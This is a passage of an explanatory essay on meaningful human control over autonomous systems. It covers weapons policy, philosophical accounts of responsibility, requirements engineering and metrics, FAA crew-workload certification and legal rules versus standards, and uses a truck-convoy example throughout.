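# Requirements and metrics for meaningful human control

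## What meaningful human control, a requirement and a metric are

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act partly on their own. People have it over a machine when they can make informed choices in time to influence what it does, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers now apply it to vehicles, industry and artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Few of them dispute that people should have such control, but there is little agreement on the harder question of how to find out whether a particular driver or commander has it.

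### From weapons to trucks

An early statement of the idea is *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. In March 2012 the group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. *Killer Robots* made that ban part of a broader argument that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Diplomats then took up the phrase in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

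The phrase's vagueness helped it gain acceptance. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say its "constructive ambiguity" eases dialogue, since delegates could use it without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported that participants at a 2014 expert meeting recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) wrote that the word "meaningful" serves mainly as a sign that the concept still needs collective definition.

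They did identify two premises behind meaningful human control. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise matters more because it separates meaningful control from *nominal control*, in which a person is part of the process but cannot in practice influence the outcome. Nominal control is enough to satisfy a rule that only requires a human "in the loop".

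Roff and Moyes went on to list what strengthens human control over any technology:

- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- the user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- a person acts in time, and someone or something can still intervene in time;
- somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

These are useful headings, but an engineer could not build to them. "Timely", on their account, may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting. They left open whether there is a basic threshold of necessary control, and whether anyone can assess which side of it a given technology falls on. They expected the line between permissible and impermissible weapons to be a political decision rather than a purely technical one.

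Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that writers now use the phrase in many contexts besides weapons, to specify the kind of control that avoids *responsibility gaps*, in which no moral agent is responsible for what an artificial system has done. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list discussions of it for automated vehicles, convoys of automated trucks, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media. DiNapoli's legal paper *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues for meaningful human control of AI by the US Department of Defense, and covers large language models and other increasingly general-purpose systems as well as weapons.

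Suppose a haulage company runs convoys of three trucks. Software steers, accelerates and brakes all three and keeps the gaps between them short. One driver sits in the cab of the first truck, watches the road and a display, and can brake, take the wheel or split the convoy up. The company's safety rules include the sentence "The driver shall keep meaningful control of the convoy." An inspector would struggle to decide from that sentence alone whether the driver did so on last night's run, even though nobody is likely to object to the rule.

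A NATO workshop on the subject, held in Berlin in October 2021, used a working definition that is a little more useful to the inspector: people have meaningful human control when they can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence the AI-based system. The driver's choice is informed if she knows that the radar on the third truck has failed, and it is a choice only if she has more than one option. She has sufficient time if the gap has not already closed when she grasps the situation, and she has influence if her command reaches the third truck's brakes. An inspector could check each of these points, but the definition does not specify how well informed the driver has to be or how much time is sufficient.

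### Tracking and tracing

Most writers on when it is fair to hold someone responsible start from a philosophical account. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue may not meet the first condition, because he knows he should help but his phobia prevents him from leaving the house. Someone who acts after brainwashing does not meet the second, because the reasons that move him are those of the person who brainwashed him.

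Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions on a single mind into two necessary conditions on a whole system of people, software and equipment.

The first is *tracking*, which means that the system must be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. The name comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this counterfactual condition to machines, and illustrate it with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program sorted new pictures without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, which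 appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. It would therefore have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Counting correct answers on the original kind of photograph could not have exposed the fault in that example, because tracking concerns what the system would do in cases that have not come up. Similarly, the fact that the convoy braked for every pedestrian in a dry summer is weak evidence that it would do so in fog. Tracking also concerns people's reasons, not just the facts of the road. For example, if the driver sees an ambulance behind her and wants to let it through, the convoy should open a gap.

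The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may justly blame her for those effects. For example, a drunk driver is in no state to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

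The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits exactly but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody has bad intentions and every necessary piece of knowledge exists somewhere. The haulage company would have the same gap if its engineers knew that the software loses the lane markings in snow but regarded the driver as the person in charge, while the driver agreed that she was in charge but had never heard about this problem.

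This account also bears on an older dispute about autonomous weapons. Some critics hold that control is meaningful only if a human operator decides on each attack close to the moment it happens. Others reply that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control does not depend on closeness in time or space, but they point out that requiring a commander to assess something does not ensure that she can. The procedures may require her to weigh, among other things, a weapon's range, the chance that an enemy tampers with its software, and its ability to comply with the laws of war in that particular place. For automated driving, they conclude that designers need data on whether drivers are able and motivated to step in when prompted, and that new forms of training and licensing may be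 needed.

On this account, the reasons a system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. If the convoy keeps to the speed limit although the driver is late and would like to go faster, it is still under human control, because it follows the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. People can also control a system and use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wanted, satisfies both conditions, which is why a court could convict her. A measure of human control would therefore not measure safety or morality, and a low accident rate alone would not show that anyone had been in control.

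The account lacks quantities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system should be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably", and they accept that in practice someone may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond. They leave others to define the threshold and the scale for measuring it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that engineers still had no clear requirements to work from, and proposed four system properties to narrow the gap between the philosophy and the practice.

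### The vocabulary of measurement

Engineers and psychologists have standard terms for what the convoy's inspector is missing, and the dispute over metrics is hard to follow without them.

A *requirement* is a statement of what a system, its users or its organisation must do or be, such as the company's sentence about the driver. A *test* is a procedure that ends in pass or fail. For example, an examiner stages a sensor fault on a closed track, and the driver passes if she stops the convoy short of a barrier. The examiner can judge this without a number. A *metric* is a fixed procedure that assigns a value on a scale, such as the number of seconds between an alarm and the driver's first press on the brake. A *threshold* is the value of the metric at which the requirement counts as met, which the company might set at four seconds.

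A metric is *reliable* if it gives the same value when someone measures the same thing again. If a driver faces the same fault on Tuesday and Wednesday and is no more tired the second time, the two braking times should be nearly the same. (Roff and Moyes apply the word to the technology itself, meaning that it seldom breaks down.) A metric is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure, so that the conclusions people draw from it hold. Braking time would be a valid metric of control if the drivers who had shorter braking times were also the ones who understood the fault and chose what to do about it.

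Fast reaction times may not be a sign of meaningful control. Like the operator at the "fire" button, a driver who presses the pedal whenever a light flashes may have no idea what has gone wrong, yet her times will be consistently excellent. Reliability is therefore easier to establish than validity. The company can establish reliability by repeating the measurement, but validity depends on what control is and on some evidence of it other than reaction times.

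*Verification* checks that a system meets its stated requirements, as when engineers time a hundred drivers and compare the results with the four-second threshold. *Validation* checks that the system and the requirements themselves serve their intended purpose. To validate the convoy, the company would have to find out whether drivers who brake within four seconds keep control of it on a wet motorway at night. The convoy can pass every verification and still fail validation if the requirement was the wrong one.

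### The exchange in Berlin

At the Berlin workshop, panelists kept repeating the maxim that without metrics there can be no requirements. Christopher Miller, who evaluated the workshop, judged it overstated but roughly right.

Taken literally, the maxim is false, since the haulage company has written a requirement without a metric. The requirement is hard to use, though. A manufacturer cannot tell from it when the design is good enough. Two inspectors who watch the same recording of a night's run may disagree about whether the driver was in control, and nothing in the requirement would settle it. Staging a fault on a closed track would give them a pass or fail result without a scale, so a metric may not be the only remedy. But someone still has to decide which fault to stage and why passing the test should count as control.

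Miller listed four things that were needed: a definition of meaningful human control, a test for it, a process, and metrics. He thought that only the definition largely existed, though he proposed a candidate metric, which he called ethical neglect tolerance. His assessment of the definition seems fair. The workshop's definition is consistent with the two conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and the inspector can learn from them what to look for in the cab, but not how much of it is enough.

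The other items were slow to arrive. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) held another symposium on meaningful human control in Amsterdam in 2024, and its summary still called for the development of "robust evaluation metrics". *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper from the same symposium, discusses crews who supervise several drones together and identifies a need for metrics of teamwork, coordination and readiness across people and machines. The STO released a research group's report on meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the group collected 17 potential methods, from design guidelines to metrics, and found broad consensus that meaningful human control is necessary but differing views on what it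 entails in practice.

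## The case that a requirement needs a valid metric

The maxim from Berlin, that without metrics there can be no requirements, is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. A requirement must divide the systems that meet it from those that do not.
2. Someone other than the designer must be able to check on which side a system falls.
3. Checking needs a procedure on which the parties agree.
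4. A procedure that measures the wrong thing certifies the wrong systems.

If all four premises hold, a requirement for human control is incomplete until it comes with an agreed procedure that really measures human control. To conclude that the requirement needs a metric, a defender of the maxim must also argue that the procedure has to give a value on a scale, because the premises do not establish this.

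The demand for a dividing line is the least controversial, because a sentence that every possible convoy satisfies places no constraint on a manufacturer. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) draws the harshest conclusion, that a requirement nothing could falsify has "nothing of the nature of a requirement", even if the customer insists on it. The haulage company's rule, "The driver shall keep meaningful control of the convoy", passes this test because a driver who falls asleep breaks it. The rule is much less helpful for judging a driver who is awake and watching the display but slow to grasp what has failed.

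The check must be open to outsiders because designers know things that others do not and profit from a favourable answer. In *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, Bail (2008) advised defence engineers to show the customer that a system works, "especially if you want to get paid". He wanted contractors to demonstrate both compliance with the requirements and the entire system at work in its real surroundings. By this standard, a convoy designer who sincerely believes that the driver is in control would still have to demonstrate both.

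*Requirements Verification and Validation Activities*, guidance from the University of Houston–Clear Lake (UHCL), warns that requirements about qualities are prone to loose definitions. It therefore asks for specific values that the customer has supplied or accepted, as in "System shall respond to temperature change input within 1 second." Agreement is harder to reach for meaningful human control, since Elands (2023) found no international consensus even on its definition. But the haulage company and its supplier can agree on a procedure for their own trucks without that consensus.

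The last premise is why the metric has to be valid. In *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) describe how people come to measure the wrong thing. They start with the measurements they know how to take and stretch them to support the conclusions they want. A haulage company could easily do this with braking times, which its trucks can log without extra effort.

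Brutzman and Blais, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, distrust any claim that does not rest on a clear answer to the question "How do you measure that?" They also warn that general metrics are elusive, and that a metric is counterproductive if it does not help to evaluate the objective. Someone who accepts both points can make few general claims about human control. They therefore propose working on one system at a time. The system's designers define the outcomes that matter and find characteristics that indicate success or failure. They then build tests that they can repeat with new software, different human supervisors and different missions. These tests could give a navy evidence about the supervision of a particular drone, but they would not produce a general measure of human control.

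### Verifiability in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which engineers usually call 29148, is an international standard for writing requirements, and it supports much of this argument. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, and a note adds that the statement does so in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". Under the standard, each requirement should also be verifiable.

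*ReqSeek* (2026), which applies the standard to pick out requirements in documents, counts a sentence with "shall" as a requirement only if it also states an obligation that someone can verify. Its example is that an invoice system shall display pending invoices in ascending order of due date. This sentence has a subject, a "shall", an action and a constraint to check the action against. The convoy rule has the first three but no constraint.

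The word "meaningful" is itself a problem. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) turns the standard's advice on language into a list of warning signs, including open-ended terms that nobody can verify and expressions with no objective definition, such as "user friendly" and "easy to use". "Meaningful control" is a similar expression. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) cites similar advice from a guide by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), which is to avoid vague terms and state a single verifiable condition. A reviewer who followed either the list or the guide would return the convoy rule to its author for revision.

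But the standard requires less than the maxim does. According to *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024), a requirement is verifiable if someone can prove "or, in the best case," measure its fulfilment. *UOOR* (2025) quotes the standard as saying that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable", and criticizes it for offering little other guidance. The review questions in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) accept any finite and affordable test, inspection or analysis. The invoice requirement contains no number, since the list is either in order or not. The standard therefore supports the demand that a requirement be checkable, and treats measurement as the best way to check it.

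A requirement can also be verifiable but aim at the wrong thing. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* objects that the IEEE's definition of "verifiable", which requires a finite and cost-effective procedure, would allow a vague requirement. The haulage company could ask each driver at the end of the shift whether she had been in control. This procedure is finite and costs almost nothing, but it would mostly reveal how drivers answer their employer. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 addresses this problem in a separate step, the validation of the requirements themselves.

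### Gilb on quantifying every quality

Tom Gilb, who developed the specification language Planguage, goes further than the standard. In *How to Quantify Quality* (2005), he adapts an old saying: "If you can't quantify it, you can't control it." In a later article, he and a co-author state that all qualities can be expressed quantitatively, and that "qualitative" does not mean unmeasurable.

In his method, the writer of a requirement first describes the ambition in words and then defines a *Scale*, which fixes what to count and in what units. A *Meter* is a practical way to measure where a system lies on the Scale. *Qualifiers* specify the people, places, times and circumstances to which a figure applies. Finally, the writer sets levels on the Scale, such as *Fail* and *Goal*.

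Gilb applies this to "environmentally friendly", a phrase about as vague as "meaningful control". His Scale is the percentage of a defined thing that defined environmental changes destroy or reduce in a defined place and period. One Goal is a loss of less than 5 percent of the local community's water after five years. His much rougher Meter consists of scientific data where they exist, opinion surveys and "admitted intuitive guesses".

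The roughness is consistent with Gilb's theory, because he separates quantification from measurement. He considers "I want to take a trip to the moon in nine picoseconds" a clear requirement, although nobody has measured anything. This separation makes his claim easier to defend but less useful to an inspector. He may well be right that every quality can have a scale, but an inspector also needs a workable Meter and a Scale that captures the quality in question.

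A metric can be easy to collect without clearly measuring the intended quality. At a conference of ACCU, a programmers' association, participants brainstormed over lunch about the qualities of music, and the resulting slides quantify "moving" as the percentage of a defined group of listeners who report a defined emotion at a defined strength. Anyone could collect those reports, but they don't establish whether a song that makes more people report tears is more moving.

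Software developers have had the same difficulty. An article in Methods & Tools reports that the team at FIRM, which had adopted Planguage, struggled to find Meters that were practical and also measured real qualities of the product. Measuring what a driver understands will probably be harder.

Gilb's supporters can reply that a poor number is still better than none. Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* includes the principle "Bad numbers beat good words", on the ground that people can systematically improve a poor quantification. This is persuasive while a design is still changing, because a team that sees a misleading number can soon replace it. It is less persuasive at an inspection, because inspectors who rely on a bad number can certify a convoy that should have failed. Gilb recognizes part of this danger and tells readers to choose the powerful Scale over the easy one.

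Glinz (2008) denies that quantifying a vague quality requirement is always the best solution, though he agrees that it is the traditional one. He shows how "The response time must be fast" can become a limit of 0.5 seconds for 98 percent of user inputs, but he would choose the form of each requirement by the risk and value at stake. His example is also unusually easy to quantify, because "fast" already refers to time, while "control" does not refer to any particular unit.

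### Three readings of the maxim

People who repeat that there can be no requirements without metrics may be making a claim about meaning, checking or usefulness, and these claims need very different support.

The claim about meaning is that the convoy rule has no definite content without a metric. This is true only if the content of a requirement is the procedure for checking it. Philosophers of science call the corresponding view of scientific concepts operationalism. The view is hard to accept here because people already agree about clear cases. A sleeping driver lacks control, and a driver who notices a fault, understands it and splits the convoy in time has it. The view also conflicts with the premise that a procedure can measure the wrong thing. If braking time defined control, it could never be a bad measure of control. Anyone who asks for a *valid* metric therefore accepts that the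 requirement had a meaning before there was a metric.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. The rule may be definite at the extremes and indefinite in between, so a threshold gives it a meaning in the middle cases that it lacked. This version requires only that the disputed cases lie in the middle, and they probably do, since most drivers on a night run are neither asleep nor perfectly alert.

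According to the claim about checking, the rule has a meaning, but nobody can tell without a metric whether a convoy meets it. For this to be true, every check that doesn't use a scale would have to fail, including inspection, expert judgement and pass-or-fail tests. The invoice example shows that the claim is false for requirements in general. It is more plausible for human control, because drivers differ from each other and the same driver differs between the first hour and the ninth. One driver coping with one staged fault is poor evidence about the others. The company would have to repeat the test with many drivers and several faults, and the share of passes is a value on a scale. Generalising from the test therefore requires a metric, even if each single trial doesn't.

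The claim about usefulness is only that a metric helps a designer see how far she still has to go and a buyer compare two suppliers. This is true if the metric is valid enough not to mislead and worth the effort of measuring, which is roughly the trade-off Glinz wants engineers to weigh. Few people would deny this claim, but it gives no reason to withhold a requirement, since the company could adopt its rule today and add a metric next year.

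Miller judges the maxim overstated but roughly right, and this judgment best fits the claim about checking. That claim is too strong for requirements in general but close to true for control by a large and varied group of operators.

### What an uncheckable requirement costs

Suppose the haulage company orders its convoy system from a manufacturer and copies the safety rule into the contract. During the acceptance trial, the radar on the third truck fails, the driver reacts late, and two trucks nearly touch. The company complains that the driver did not have meaningful control. The manufacturer answers that she had a display, a brake pedal and two days of training. Nothing in the contract settles who is right, so if the company refuses delivery on this ground, it risks a lawsuit that it may lose.

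At the Berlin workshop, Johannes Pellenz made the case from the perspective of procurement, where a buyer must be able to hold a supplier to a requirement. He therefore wanted metrics, but he doubted that they would be easy to define. The trouble at FIRM supports his doubt. A buyer who accepts both points needs a metric but may not have a good one by the date of the tender.

Regulators face a similar difficulty. To fine the haulage company, an authority has to show that the company broke the rule and treat other companies the same way. If it relies on an inspector's impression of a recording, the company's lawyers will find another expert with a different impression. The authority may be able to punish only flagrant cases, such as an empty cab.

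This leaves plenty of room for nominal control. The cheapest design that fits the wording of the rule is a person in a seat with a pedal. A manufacturer who pays for a clearer display and an earlier warning must charge more, with nothing on the certificate to justify the price, so the better design tends to lose the tender. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* makes the related argument that Western reforms built on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only together with international commitments that others can verify, because unilateral restraint disadvantages only the state that exercises it. Even a good metric would not be enough to verify those commitments, since inspectors would also need access to the other side's weapons.

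An invalid metric would leave the buyer and the regulator with all of these problems. The person in the seat would still pass, and the manufacturer could then cite the test result in its defence.

### The convoy requirement with numbers

Written in Gilb's manner, the company's rule might look like this. The figures are only illustrations.

- **Scale:** the percentage of drivers who respond correctly to a staged event. A response is correct if, within four seconds of the alarm, the driver chooses an action that the company and the inspector listed beforehand as suitable, the trucks carry it out, and she can explain afterwards what had happened and on which truck.
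- **Meter:** the inspector picks sixty drivers from the roster. Each drives for two hours on a closed track and meets one event at a moment she cannot predict. It may be a radar failure on the third truck, a brake fault on the second or a false alarm. The same tone announces all three.
- **Conditions:** night, wet road, 80 kilometres per hour, last third of a normal shift.
- **Fail level:** fewer than 57 correct responses out of sixty.

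Because one tone announces three different events, a driver who brakes hard at every alarm will often be wrong. Hard braking at the front is dangerous if the third truck can no longer sense the gap ahead of it, and a false alarm calls for no braking at all. The company would also have to justify the four seconds by showing that the gaps between the trucks stay safe for that long, since the convoy covers about 89 metres in that time at 80 kilometres per hour.

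The number of drivers tested matters as much as the pass mark. If only 90 percent of the company's drivers would respond correctly, a random group of sixty would still reach a pass mark of 57 about one time in seven. If the pass mark were sixty, such a group would almost never pass, but a group drawn from drivers of whom 98 percent would respond correctly would fail about seven times in ten. Someone has to decide which of these errors is worse, and that decision can't be derived from statistics.

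The rewrite keeps much of the Berlin definition. The four seconds cover time, the condition that the trucks obey covers influence, and the driver's explanation covers information. Two inspectors with the same sixty recordings should come to nearly the same count, and the company can refuse delivery if the count is 55.

The test keeps only part of the idea of choice. The driver has several options, but the test marks her against a list that other people wrote, and she fails if she has a good reason that they did not think of. None of the three events involves a purpose of her own, such as opening a gap for an ambulance, so the test barely measures Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Gilb would advise the company to add more Scales, as he does when he splits "environmentally friendly" into air, water, earth, predators and animals. One could be the percentage of the driver's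 ordinary requests that the convoy carries out safely.

Sixty good responses show almost nothing about responsibility. They do not show that any driver knew others might justly blame her, or that the engineers had told her about the lane markings in snow. The company could cover some of this with a briefing and a signed record, neither of which needs a measurement scale.

The original rule also applied to every situation on the road, while the rewrite applies to three events on a wet night. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* argues that tests can show only that a requirement is satisfied in specific instances, and criticises supposedly measurable criteria that take a percentage of an unbounded set. "95 percent of all faults" would be one such criterion, because nobody can list all the faults. The company avoids this problem by naming three events, but its requirement does not cover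 any others.

Finally, the new rule is about a percentage of drivers on a test track, whereas the old one was about the driver on each run. An inspector can't tell from a score of 58 out of 60 whether a particular driver had control of the convoy last night. She would need a measure taken during that run.

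## The case that requirements can come first

If the haulage company postpones its rule until there is a valid metric of control, its convoys will run without the rule, perhaps for years. People who would rather adopt it now can argue from how engineers verify, how courts apply broad duties, and how scientists came to measure temperature. These arguments are independent, so an objection to one doesn't affect the others.

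### Verifying without measuring

NASA lists four verification methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* explains that inspection means reviewing documents, drawings or code without running the product. An inspector could read the convoy's wiring diagram and confirm that the driver's brake pedal is connected to all three trucks.

Analysis uses mathematical models. An engineer could use the braking distances and the radio link's delay to calculate how long the gaps stay safe after a radar fails. O'Reilly's *Prepare VVT Products*, a textbook chapter, recommends analysis where other methods are impossible, too expensive or dangerous, as with test flights outside an aircraft's normal limits.

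In a demonstration, someone operates the system to show that it meets the requirement. The driver might split the convoy on a closed track while the inspector watches. A test, in the narrow sense, adds controlled conditions and instruments, and compares the recorded data with expected values. But GlobalSpec's *System Verification* reports that some engineers call all four methods tests, while a US military standard treats all four as kinds of inspection.

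Measurement is thus only one of several sources of evidence. SEBoK's *System Verification*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, lists it beside inspection, testing, analysis and calculation. The argument for metrics needed a checking procedure that the parties agree on, and any of the other four methods can supply one. The calculation about the gaps uses many numbers to describe the trucks, but it does not require a number for human control.

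These examples are easy to verify because they concern equipment. It is harder to verify whether a person can cope with the equipment, and aviation has the longest experience with that question.

### The minimum flight crew

Aircraft manufacturers have to establish how many people it takes to fly an airliner safely. The US rule, 14 CFR 25.1523 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew*, 2014), consists of one sentence and a reference to an appendix. The sentence requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", taking into account the workload on individual crew members, how easily they can reach and operate the necessary controls, and the kind of operation authorised.

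The criteria are in Appendix D, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2011) divides a crew's work into six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists ten workload factors. Some concern the cockpit, such as how conspicuous the failure warnings are and how far they direct the crew to the right corrective action. Others concern the people, such as how much concentrated effort it takes to diagnose a malfunction and for how long, or the possibility that a pilot becomes incapacitated.

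Neither the rule nor the appendix sets a numerical limit on workload. Legislators and regulators have evidently accepted this, since CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 25*, which the site checked for updates in June 2026, lists no amendment after 1965.

Manufacturers show compliance largely through pilots' judgement. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993) sets out one acceptable method of showing compliance. This advisory circular followed a dispute over whether two pilots could safely operate a new generation of jets. It is not mandatory, but the FAA still lists it as active.

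The manufacturer begins with analysis, which may include calculating workload as the percentage of the available time that the crew's tasks take. If the tasks in one phase of an approach take 45 seconds and the crew has 60, the workload is 75 percent. The FAA warns that there is no absolute standard for interpreting such figures. The figures help identify where a new cockpit gives the crew more work, and engineers can compare them with figures for aircraft already in service.

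Pilots then fly the aircraft on realistic routes, in bad weather and dense traffic, with simulated failures. If the operating rules require at least two pilots, one scenario must have a crew member become totally incapacitated. The FAA recommends that some of the evaluators be airline pilots who routinely fly similar aircraft, so that test pilots are not the only judges. Evaluators fill in questionnaires on the workload factors and compare each task with the same task in a reference cockpit. Observers record errors and missed communications.

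The FAA asks for "coarse rankings" at this stage because the criteria, the pilots' abilities and the test conditions vary too much for precise measurement. A higher workload does not by itself disqualify the aircraft. The certification team must agree that suitably trained pilots can do all the listed work.

The individual rankings are values on a scale, so a defender of the maxim could reply that the FAA does use metrics. But no threshold turns the rankings into a verdict, and the rule had been in force for decades before the FAA issued this circular. More elaborate instruments came later still, such as the rating scales and the form for collecting workload data in the FAA's *AC 23.1523* (2005), which covers small aeroplanes.

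A more serious objection is that the method depends on comparison with an existing design. Manufacturers usually justify a new cockpit by comparing it with one already proven in service. The FAA concedes that this comparison may be less useful when a design significantly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties. Realistic simulation or flight tests may then be necessary. If traditional methods can't assess the changes, the manufacturer should propose others, with data on their validity and reliability.

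The convoy is that kind of change. Its natural reference is a driver in a single truck, but that driver steers, while the convoy driver mostly watches. Few people have supervised three trucks for long enough to know what a normal workload feels like. It also matters whom the company asks. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, an aviation white paper, finds that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots, and the haulage company would have even less guidance. Finally, workload is only part of control, because a driver with almost nothing to do may have stopped paying attention.

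The precedent is therefore good evidence that a requirement about people can work without a numerical limit when there are experienced judges and a trusted earlier design. It is weaker evidence that one can work for a new kind of machine, the case in which people most often ask for meaningful human control.

### Glinz on the price of a number

Even an available measure may not be worth its cost. Martin Glinz defines a requirement's value as the benefit of reducing the risk that developers build the wrong system, minus the cost of specifying the requirement. On this view, quantifying a requirement is worthwhile only if misunderstanding it would be expensive enough. A laboratory study of contrast thresholds would cost the haulage company more than the mistake it prevented, so the company might reasonably write that the convoy's display must be "easy to read at night", show a prototype to six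 drivers, and change the colours if they complain.

Glinz's criterion gives a different result for the rule about control, which is a strong candidate for quantification. A misunderstanding there could kill someone, the manufacturer has a financial interest in reading vague words in its own favour, and the mistake may become apparent only after the trucks are on the road. By his argument, the company can put off quantifying the rule only while a usable metric would cost more to develop than the risk it removes, or while the company can reduce that risk more cheaply in other ways, such as running the convoy only in daylight.

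### Open standards in law

The law of negligence already requires drivers to take reasonable care without quantifying it, and courts decide case by case what that involves. The US Supreme Court once tried to be more exact, in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a case about a driver killed by a train at a crossing. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look.

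Seven years later, *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* concerned a truck driver who had stopped and listened but had not got out. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless or even dangerous, because a train can arrive while the driver walks back to his seat. The Court limited the earlier decision and let a jury decide whether the driver had been careful. Holmes's rule was easy to check, but it did not reliably identify careful drivers. The Court could correct that mistake with only the open standard to guide it, and an invalid metric of control might need the same kind of correction.

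*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, explains the drawback of such flexibility. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*, because a court decides that afterward. Rules take more effort to make, since someone has to investigate and decide beforehand, but standards take more effort to use, since everyone who consults or applies them has to work out what they mean for the case at hand.

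The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a regulator would have to spend 2 million euros on research and hearings to write a precise rule on convoy drivers, and that each assessment of a convoy costs 5,000 euros more under an open standard. The rule pays for itself after 400 assessments. With ten convoys on the road the standard is cheaper, and with ten thousand the rule is. (The figures are invented and leave out the cost of accidents, which could shift the balance either way.)

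Those who must comply bear much of the extra cost of a standard. Under the sentence about meaningful control, the haulage company has to guess how a court will one day judge its display, its shift lengths and its two days of training. It can pay lawyers and engineers for a prediction or act on a hunch. It buys equipment that no court would have demanded if its guess is too strict, and endangers people and incurs liability if its guess is too loose. Good advice is also harder to afford for a firm with one convoy than for a large manufacturer, which can spread the cost over thousands of trucks.

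The success of reasonable care as a legal standard may also not carry over to human control. Jurors know from ordinary life what careful driving looks like, but hardly any have supervised a convoy. Accidents bring a steady supply of cases to court, whereas a driver who understood nothing all night but met no trouble leaves no victim and no lawsuit. When courts do hear a case, they have to establish what the driver knew and what she could still have done, and they face the same conflict between experts as a regulator. Military cases may seldom reach court.

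Kaplow's analysis still supports starting with a standard while convoys are rare and nobody knows which details matter. Legislators have in effect done this with broad duties of human oversight. The analysis also implies that something more precise should replace the standard once the same questions keep recurring.

### How the thermometer came before the theory

Early researchers studying heat had to measure temperature before they could define it precisely. To show that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the true temperature at each step, which required a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they resolved this circularity.

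People began with sensation. They agreed that boiling water is hotter than ice, though they could not say by how much. That was enough to justify the thermoscope, an instrument without numbers in which a fluid moves one way when things feel warmer and the other way when they feel colder. Once people trusted it, they could use it to correct the sensations they had relied on to justify it. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The thermoscope gives one reading for the lukewarm water, and people reasonably concluded that the sensations were wrong.

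A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, but experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and with the air dissolved in the water. Measuring the steam gave a steadier reading. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared kinds of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right. He required only that thermometers of one kind agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

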